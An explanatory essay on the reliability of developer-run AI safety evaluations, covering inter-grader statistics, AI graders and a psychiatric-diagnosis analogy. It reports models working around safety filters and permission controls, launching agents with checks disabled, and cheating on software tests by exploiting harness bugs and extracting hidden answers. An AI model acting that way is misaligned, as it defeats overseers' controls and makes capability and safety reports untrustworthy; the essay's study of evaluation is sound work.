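# How far to trust AI evaluations run by the developer

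## What is a developer-run evaluation, and where can it go wrong?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies that build large AI models run evaluations during training and before release, and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Some tests measure useful skills, such as programming, and others measure dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In a developer-run evaluation, the company that built the model also designs the test, runs it, scores it and reports the results.

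Most public data on model safety come from developers' own testing, as iAfrica reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran most of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. The results matter because Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have policies that tie precautions to levels of danger. Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a given level.

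The science behind these tests is young. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, that are working together to build common ways of measuring advanced AI (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, took the view in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that even independent tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

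### One test from start to finish

To test for a dangerous capability, a developer first chooses a threat. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2. The choice of threat limits what the test can find. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that performance varied so much between branches of the field that a low score in one is weak evidence about the others.

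Evaluators can't safely ask volunteers to design a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that calls on similar skills. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare earths. They used the model to produce reports, which graders then scored. A proxy can be easier or harder than the real task, and evaluators can't tell which from the score. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI on a test in which a model invents new methods for computational biology. OpenAI believes the test is a "useful proxy" for the kind of scientific creativity that might open unforeseen routes to harm. That may be right, but the claim needs separate evidence.

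The developer then chooses which version of the model to test. Companies save many snapshots during training and often keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and answers requests the public version would refuse. A developer who tests the public version may record a refusal where the helpful-only version would have given a competent answer. The choice of version can greatly change the result, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, tested several configurations of one OpenAI model on requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. The first variant it received with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, as did every variant with the full production safeguards.

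A harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and limits during the test. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model to perform at its best, for instance by rewriting prompts or training it further on similar tasks. With too little elicitation, a capable model looks harmless. But testers overestimate the model if they tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use and not necessarily to the model's ability. A determined attacker might have fixed these problems, in which case the exercise understated the danger.

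The number of runs matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The scores that SecureBio plots for its virology test are based on at least ten runs through the questions. When people take part in an evaluation, the developer also decides how expert they are, how long they have and whether they may use the internet. It also needs some idea of how they would have done without the model. Graders in the Mythos 5.2 exercise estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A group that did the same work unaided would give a firmer comparison than these estimates.

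A grader, either a person or another AI model, then judges whether each answer succeeds, usually against a written list of what a good answer contains. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari relays a warning from Anthropic that an AI grader may pass a response as safe because it includes a caution, even though it also contains harmful information. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology scores, and the first variant scored about 61% this way, against 21.6% for human experts. Counting refusals as failures would lower the score of any variant that refused, and would better reflect the help an ordinary user gets.

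The developer then compares the results with a threshold. No report in Anthropic's exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. thezvi agreed with the verdict but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what higher score would have changed it. The AI Security Institute aims to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold. Developers' thresholds often leave more room for judgment. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI decides how many systems that requires. OpenAI also decides which tests count toward the verdict. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for each danger level and another of "additional informational assessments". Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's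 *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A revision may correct a poorly set threshold, but the company making the change has models that are approaching that threshold.

The last step is to state a conclusion in the system card. Anthropic wrote that it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It reasoned that the new model differed only modestly from the older one and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older one below CB-2. This approach is sensible for a single release, but modest differences can add up to a large one over several releases.

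Even when a result crosses a threshold, the developer still chooses how to describe it. Anthropic had a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 run a simulated covert influence campaign, and the variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score so near the top that it no longer separates them) and because the targets were simulated. Both are fair objections to the test. But Anthropic knew before the run that the targets were simulated, which raises the question of whether it would have set aside a low score for the same reason.

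### Who runs the test, and how others can check it

Discussions of AI testing use the following terms, often loosely.

- First-party evaluation: the developer tests its own model. Example: Anthropic scores Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's influence-campaign test.
- Second-party evaluation: an outsider tests the model under contract to the developer. Example: a laboratory signs a non-disclosure agreement and tests an unreleased model, on the terms set out in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).
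- Third-party evaluation: an outsider who is not under the developer's control tests the model. Example: the start-up Gray Swan, which says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings, compares many companies' models on 17 benchmarks.
- Reliability: the test gives the same result when someone repeats it or when a different grader marks it. Example: two biologists mark the same laboratory plan separately, and both give it 3 out of 10.
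- Validity: the test measures what its makers claim. Example: models that score well on a virology exam also prove better at rescuing failed experiments.
- Re-run: someone else carries out the same test with the same tasks and scoring. Example: a university team takes the developer's questions and grading code and gets nearly the same score.
- Independent replication: outsiders check the same claim with tasks, a harness or scoring of their own choosing. Example: a developer reports that its model outdoes virologists, and SecureBio checks this with its own questions.
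- Review of a developer's report: outsiders examine the methods and evidence without running the test. Example: experts read OpenAI's account of an experiment and recommend changes.
- Field validation: someone compares the test result with what happens in ordinary use. Example: a company checks whether the rate of harmful answers in its test matches the rate in real conversations.

OpenAI calls all its outside assessors "third party", but in the stricter sense of the term they are second parties, because they sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish.

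A test can be reliable without being valid. Kumari's example, drawn from Anthropic's research, is a model that refuses every question about suicide. Two graders will rarely disagree about whether the model refused, and a second run will produce much the same count. The model earns an excellent score, but a person in distress gets neither an empathetic reply nor guidance towards human help, so the score is a poor measure of safety.

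An independent test can still be unreliable. The AI Security Institute belongs to a government and has no model to sell, but when it has specialists probe a model by hand, it usually tests each scenario only once. Nobody can tell from a single session whether a second specialist would have reached the same conclusion. If one specialist judged the model's advice dangerous and another thought it trivial, a reader would not know what to believe, even though both were free of the developer's influence.

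### Why developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to evaluate their own models, the most obvious being that they have more time than outsiders. They have access to a model from the first day of training and can fix faults as they appear. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An evaluator on that schedule can catch problems but has little time for slow experiments.

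Some tests also need computing power and engineering that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model towards harmful uses to estimate how dangerous a malicious person could make it. OpenAI judged that outside groups could not practically repeat this, so it asked them to review its methods and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and explained why it did not adopt some recommendations. Such a review can expose a weak method but is less likely to catch an error in data that the reviewers did not generate.

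Developers hold data that nobody else has. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, and very rare cases in which it launched more agents with permission checks disabled. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so an evaluator with a few weeks' access would probably never see one. Developers can also pay for new test material. Turner reports that, for one biology test, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

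The people who trained a model also often know best how to get good work out of it. SecureBio, for example, took suggestions from OpenAI on how to elicit the model's full abilities, while keeping control of its own methods.

All of this supports in-house testing as a first line of defence, but the 2.1% refusal rate that SecureBio found shows that outside testing is still useful. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, adds that developers cannot find every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered.

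### What the tester stands to gain

The main worry is that the company running the test benefits from a particular result. If it finds that its model is dangerous, it may have to delay the release or add safeguards that get in customers' way. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless uses. A great deal of money is also at stake. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report that unnamed staff feared their leaders would put profits before safety.

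A developer benefits from a high score in programming and a low one in weapons design, so it has a motive to try harder to draw out the model's abilities in the first test than in the second. This can skew the results even if nobody falsifies anything, because most of the choices made between identifying a threat and publishing the system card have several defensible answers. A team that wants to ship a product may pick the convenient answer each time without noticing.

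Developers do sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger level for biological weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope. But outsiders cannot count the borderline results that a company resolved in its own favour and never described. Anthropic has written that companies do much of the research on testing models for unwanted behaviour internally and publish it late or not at all, and that this creates opportunities for blind spots.

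## How is agreement between graders measured, and how well do AI graders agree?

Some borderline results in a system card depend on one grader's verdict about one transcript, the record of everything a model wrote and did in a run. Suppose a model gives half of a dangerous recipe and adds a warning. One grader marks the answer unsafe, while another considers it harmless because half the recipe is missing. A developer that uses only the second grader will publish a lower violation rate, and readers won't know that a judgement call produced it. Researchers can check for this by having two or more graders judge the same transcripts separately and comparing their verdicts.

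The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of transcripts on which the verdicts match. It can mislead badly. Two graders who call nearly everything safe will match most of the time even if neither of them reads a word. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that takes out the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the graders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. The numerator is therefore their agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

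### A worked example

Two graders each judge two batches of 100 transcripts. Violations are rare in the first batch and common in the second.

| | Rare violations | Common violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say "safe" | 90 | 46 |
| Both graders say "unsafe" | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first grader says "unsafe" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second grader says "unsafe" | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement (Po) | 92% | 92% |
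| Chance agreement (Pe) | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first batch, each grader calls 94 transcripts safe and 6 unsafe. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have said "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36%, of the transcripts and "unsafe" on 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 88.7%. The graders actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. In the second batch, each grader splits the verdicts evenly, so chance agreement is only 50%, and the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

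The raw counts show why the two results should be treated differently. In the first batch, the two graders agreed on only two of the ten transcripts that at least one of them flagged. In the second, they agreed on 46 of 54. Both graders in the first batch would report a violation rate of 6%, so a system card would give the same figure whichever of them the developer had hired, even though they mostly disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

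### Why rare violations matter so much

Safety tests often look for things that rarely happen, so the first batch is closer to what a developer faces. Some statisticians have come close to dismissing a low kappa like this one as a quirk of the formula. Grove and colleagues advised in 1981 against using kappa at all when the condition affects 5% of cases or fewer.

A second calculation suggests that the low figure describes a real problem. It assumes two graders who each catch 95% of true violations and clear 95% of harmless transcripts, and whose mistakes are unrelated. If half of the transcripts contain a violation, the graders agree 90.5% of the time and kappa is 0.81. If only 2% do, agreement stays the same but kappa drops to 0.25. The graders are as skilled as before, but most of their flags are now false alarms. Out of every 100 transcripts, each grader flags about 6.8, of which 1.9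 are true violations and 4.9 are harmless. The measured violation rate is more than three times the true one, and grading more transcripts would not bring it down.

Real data can give equally odd results. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) compared the diagnoses that two editions of the American psychiatric manual gave the same 370 drug users. For amphetamine dependence, the editions agreed on 88% of people. One edition classed 13% as dependent and the other only 2%, so chance agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.18. Yule's Y and Yule's Q, two older statistics that some researchers preferred because they thought them less affected by how rare a condition is, were 0.65 and 0.87 for the same people. Anyone free to choose the statistic after seeing the data could have reported either poor or excellent agreement. Langenbucher and colleagues recommended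 kappa for most purposes.

Another finding by Langenbucher and colleagues matters for AI testing. Agreement was higher in groups where fewer people were ill, the opposite of what many researchers had assumed. For opiate dependence, kappa was 0.90 in the full sample, where about one person in six was dependent, and 0.73 in the most severely affected group, where about seven in ten were. They attribute this to the many people in the full sample who had no symptoms at all, whom almost any set of rules would classify correctly. The earlier theory had assumed that graders identify healthy people equally well in every sample.

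Both effects can occur in an AI evaluation. Suppose two graders mark 50 difficult transcripts. They agree that 20 are unsafe and 20 are safe, and disagree on the other ten, with each grader marking five of those unsafe. Kappa is 0.60. Adding 950 requests for cake recipes and holiday plans, all of which both graders mark safe, raises kappa to 0.79, although neither grader has become better at judging the difficult transcripts. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the sample, which the developer usually picks. Publishing the four counts separately for easy and difficult transcripts would take very little space in a system card.

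### When there are more than two graders

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two graders who have both judged every case, but large evaluations rarely work that way. A developer may hire 20 biologists and give each a different handful of answers, so most grader–answer pairs have no grade.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement even when the number of graders varies from case to case or some verdicts are missing. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the disagreement among the graders and De is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Alpha can also take account of how far apart two scores are. On a ten-point scale for the feasibility of a weapons plan, a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 3 against a 9. Plain kappa treats the two disagreements as equal, though a weighted version can account for the difference.

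Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, used alpha for a study in which each doctor diagnosed only some of the cases. They gave 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries two of nine written cases each, chosen at random, and collected 1,902 diagnoses. Alpha was 0.48. Chance agreement was only 13.1%, because the doctors chose from a long list of diagnoses and not between two verdicts. Two doctors would therefore agree on about 55% of cases, which is the 13.1% expected by chance plus 48% of the remaining 86.9 points. By Krippendorff's conventions, which the study followed, an alpha of 0.80 or more is acceptable, 0.67 to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

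Like experts who grade a model's answers, these doctors were trained and read identical text. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among residents, a gap small enough to be due to chance, so a developer can't assume that more senior graders will agree with each other. The difficulty also varied greatly between cases. About 94% of doctors gave the reference diagnosis for the case of bipolar disorder, but 37% did for one of the cases of schizophrenia. An overall figure hides such differences, and in a safety test, a release decision may well depend on the cases that split the graders.

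Written cases are a simplified setting, and psychiatric diagnosis is a different task from judging whether a protocol would work, so the study can't be used to estimate agreement in AI evaluations. But it is evidence against the assumption that qualified people with a shared rulebook will usually agree.

### Small samples

A kappa based on 100 transcripts is an estimate, and it needs an interval to show how far it might be from the value a much larger sample would give. For the batch with rare violations, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, so the graders might agree no better than chance, or they might agree fairly well. For the batch with common violations, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95.

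The first interval is wide because nearly all the information comes from the ten flagged transcripts. If one grader had changed a single verdict, so that the graders agreed on three violations instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. With 1,000 transcripts in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.18 to 0.40, narrow enough to call the agreement poor.

Boberg and colleagues' results show the same pattern in smaller groups of graders. Their interval ran from 0.47 to 0.53 for 639 psychiatrists and from 0.40 to 0.56 for 117 other doctors. But extra graders reduce only one kind of uncertainty. All of these doctors judged the same nine cases, so adding many more doctors would reveal little about how doctors would judge a tenth case. A developer who has 50 experts grade eight model answers has the same problem.

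### The ceiling on what a score can predict

Disagreement between graders also limits how well a test can predict anything else. The reasoning goes back to Charles Spearman, who set it out in 1904. Treat each score as the sum of a true value and a random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. If two graders' errors are unrelated and of similar size, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of one grader. (When two graders give yes-or-no verdicts and flag equal numbers of transcripts, kappa is exactly this correlation, so the 0.29 and 0.84 above can serve as reliabilities.)

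Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Spearman's result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the transcripts that graders flag in a test resemble the conversations that go on to harm people, and researchers can measure harm with a reliability of 0.80. The ceiling on the observed correlation is 0.82 if the grading has a reliability of 0.84, but only 0.48 if it has a reliability of 0.29. If the researchers observed a correlation of 0.40 with the less reliable grading, they might conclude that the test was a weak guide to harm, when the correlation was low mainly because the grading was unreliable.

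Averaging several graders raises the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, the mean of five graders whose individual reliability is 0.29 has a reliability of 0.67. This is the usual argument for using a panel, and one reason to be interested in AI graders, since a developer can run five of them for very little money. But the calculation requires the graders' errors to be unrelated. An error that all five share doesn't average out, and it counts as part of the "true value" in Spearman's model because the graders agree on it. A panel whose graders all make the same mistakes will therefore appear highly reliable.

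### AI models as graders

Developers use AI graders mainly because people can't read everything that needs checking. At Anthropic, more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's online monitor checked over a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which examines activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human.

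Percent agreement is almost useless when blocks are this rare. A monitor that never blocked anything would agree with Anthropic's on 99.998% of decisions. Reviewers who check the 50 most urgent cases can count the false alarms among them, but not the dangerous actions the system never flagged. To estimate how many it missed, they would have to read transcripts that the system had passed. A random sample of those would be nearly all harmless, so they would do better to oversample the transcripts that came close to being flagged, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

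Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (November 2026). Experts should first grade a sample separately, so that the developer knows how well they agree with one another. The AI grader then grades the same sample. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.50 with each other and the AI grader reaches 0.50 with each of them, it is doing about as well as a third expert would. If the experts reach 0.85 and the AI grader 0.50, it is missing something that they can see. The AI grader's agreement figure alone doesn't distinguish between these situations. One sample isn't enough, because a grader that works on refusals to simple requests may fail on long conversations in which a user extracts harmful information a little at a time.

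Comparing AI graders with each other is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own* describes research by Goel and colleagues (2025) on how far models share mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers built a measure, CAPA, that subtracts the agreement expected from each model's accuracy, much as kappa subtracts the agreement expected from each grader's habits. They applied it to more than 130 language models and found that errors grew more alike as models became more capable. When models acted as judges, they gave better scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance.

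These findings are what one would expect from models trained on similar data with similar methods, and the resemblance should be strongest within one company's family of models. They also weaken the case for using a rival company's model as the grader, although that is probably still better than using a close relative of the model being tested. The size of the effect in safety testing is still unknown. The researchers said CAPA needed further work before it could cover free-text answers, which make up most of what safety graders read.

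Graders can agree perfectly and still make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 transcripts contain ten violations, and in six of them the model gives harmful instructions along with a polite caution. Two graders from the same family both pass these six as safe, catch the other four and clear everything else. They agree on every transcript, so their kappa is 1. A human expert who catches all ten violations and clears the rest would agree with either grader on 94% of transcripts, with a kappa of 0.55. The developer would report a violation rate of 4% when the true rate was 10%. Adding a third grader from the same family would make the report look more reliable without correcting the error.

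### When Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a prominent case of a company using its own models as raters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale it uses, from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

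Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records that included Slack messages. The models placed 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

The figures imply that about two-thirds of the work sat at AL3, just below the level that produced the headlines. The boundary depends on phrases such as "large portions" and "most", and on the difference between directing a task closely and supervising it, so reasonable people could disagree about many cases. If the raters had wrongly promoted one AL3 task in ten to AL4 and made no opposite errors, the true share of AI-led work would have been about 19% instead of 26%. Several Claude models could make the same mistake, for example by giving too little weight to a corridor conversation that redirected a project but never reached Slack. They might also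 err the other way, by treating a researcher's routine approval as close direction.

The rise over six months is harder to explain as a rating error. A rater that wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 would have done so in February as well, and would then have put more than 1% of the work at AL4 unless AL3 work was also scarce. The low February figure is therefore evidence against a constant bias, but a bias could have grown, perhaps because staff began to record their work differently or because Anthropic changed the rating model. The direction of the trend seems fairly secure, much more so than the exact level.

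Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to monitor measures like this one. A useful first task would be to have several people rate a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings, and to publish the alpha both for the people alone and with Claude included. A model from another company could rate the same sample.

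Human raters might not agree either. METR, a Berkeley research group that tests what AI models can do, studied the related question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain. Speed and share of work are different quantities, since an AI could lead a quarter of the tasks without making the whole much faster. But if people with that much access could interpret the evidence in several ways, a single rating by one family of models should have wide error bars.

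### Disagreement that has nothing to do with graders

Two evaluators can report different scores even when they would agree about every transcript, because the model may have behaved differently in each evaluation. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, a perfect grader's verdicts on two separate runs will match only half the time, which could be mistaken for grading no better than chance. To measure agreement between graders, researchers therefore have to give them the same transcripts. A developer who wants to know how much the model varies should instead run each task several times and keep the grader fixed. AI graders need a further check, because they may give a different verdict when they read the same transcript again.

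The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to locate its limit. Adding another grader would not have narrowed that interval, though adding harder tasks might have.

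The scoring rule determines how much credit a run earns once everyone agrees on what happened in it. METR (2026) encountered an extreme case in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the problem within the expected limits. In one case, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

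METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The rule also changes how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

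Counting a run as a failure when the model cheated seems fair to anyone who wants to use it for programming, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it may have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. That is the more worrying mistake in a test for dangerous abilities. Counting the run as a success avoids this mistake but treats a flaw in the test as evidence of engineering skill. Excluding the runs also skews the result, because the model didn't cheat at random. This left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

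Graders can still disagree about what counts as cheating, because someone has to decide whether a particular trick broke the terms of the task before METR can apply any rule. METR also believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Better agreement among reviewers would make the count of cheating runs more reliable, but someone would still have to decide how to score those runs.

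Choosing a rule in advance at least prevents an evaluator from picking the most convenient answer. METR could have followed its standard rule and published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which would have looked comparable with its earlier results. Instead, it published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

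## What happened when psychiatry's reformers tested their own manual?

Psychiatrists had trouble agreeing with one another on diagnoses. To try to solve this, a group of American researchers rewrote their profession's diagnostic manual in the 1970s, then tested the new edition themselves. This was an advocate-run trial, a study run by people already committed to the thing being tested. A developer that evaluates its own model is in a similar position. Other researchers have had more than 40 years to check psychiatry's results.

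The manual is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. Its second edition, DSM-II (1968), described many disorders only vaguely. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a 1970 study that compared hospital admissions in New York and London. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York psychiatrists diagnosed with schizophrenia. Psychiatrists also disagreed when they saw the same patient. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on a specific diagnosis 54% of the time.

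### The case against the old manual

Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, used kappa to recalculate the results of six earlier studies. According to Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, the kappas covered 18 diagnostic categories, ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss considered agreement satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, alcoholism and organic brain syndrome (mental disturbance with a physical cause in the brain). They rated agreement "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else.

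They also argued that an unreliable system of diagnosis must be invalid. Strictly, this goes too far, because under Spearman's formula a diagnosis with a reliability of 0.52 could still correlate at up to 0.72 with a perfectly measured outcome, such as response to treatment. But low reliability does limit validity, and the argument gave psychiatrists a reason to deal with reliability first. Kirk and Kutchins, who became persistent critics of the manual, point out that the same numbers could have been described more kindly, since psychiatrists had done considerably better than chance in every category of every study.

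Robert Spitzer and his colleagues were already working on a remedy. They were writing explicit criteria, which list the symptoms a patient must have before a clinician may use a diagnosis, and developing structured interviews, which tell the clinician what to ask. The 1974 paper ended by referring readers to this research. At about the same time, Spitzer became head of the task force for the manual's third edition, DSM-III, which made explicit criteria the basis of diagnosis.

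By the end of the decade, he had published the case against the old manual, led the work on its replacement and co-written the first report on whether the replacement was reliable. He may have been scrupulous throughout, but he would have found a poor result very unwelcome.

### The 1979 field trial

The developers asked clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, independently diagnose several patients using the draft manual and send in the results. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) covers the first phase, which included 281 adults. For some patients, both clinicians took part in the same interview and then made their own diagnoses, while for others they held separate interviews.

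| Overall kappa | Joint interviews | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Axis I (most clinical disorders) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Axis II (personality disorders and specific developmental disorders) | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Agreement was higher in joint interviews because both clinicians heard the same answers. A review of Kirk and Kutchins's book *The Selling of DSM* explains two of the sources of disagreement they discuss. Information variance arises when clinicians ask different questions and hear different answers, and criterion variance arises when they interpret the same information differently. A joint interview removes most of the information variance. A patient who seeks a second opinion normally has a second interview, so 0.66 is a better guide than 0.78 to how often the second clinician would agree with the first.

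Spitzer, Forman and Nee concluded that reliability was generally higher than with earlier editions and suggested that the new criteria might be one reason. In the manual, published in 1980, the developers claimed "far greater reliability" than DSM-II. Others soon repeated the claim. Matarazzo argued in *The reliability of psychiatric and psychological diagnosis* that recent research had dramatically changed what one could conclude about the fallibility of diagnosis. In 1984 the prominent psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that psychiatry had solved the reliability problem in principle.

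### Why the 1979 figures were probably too high

In a letter titled *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) used the results of the 1979 trial as a benchmark. The researchers who later ran the field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, replied with the criticism that clinicians in the 1979 trial had chosen which patients to include, and that the organisers had trusted them to report every result. Clinicians with a free choice may pick patients whose problems are clear, perhaps because they are easier to interview. This can make a large difference to agreement, which in the study by Beck and colleagues was 54% overall but 81% for the patients about whom both psychiatrists felt certain.

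*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) described the 1979 sampling as random. That is hard to reconcile with the DSM-5 researchers' own 2012 reply, or with Kirk and Kutchins's account of clinicians who volunteered and recruited a colleague.

The organisers also trusted that the two clinicians hadn't compared notes. Even a little sharing could have inflated the measured agreement. Suppose the true kappa was 0.50, and hints from a colleague or glances at patients' files removed one in three disagreements. Kappa would rise to about 0.67, almost exactly the figure Spitzer and colleagues reported for separate interviews. There is no evidence that this happened, but the study's design made it impossible to rule out.

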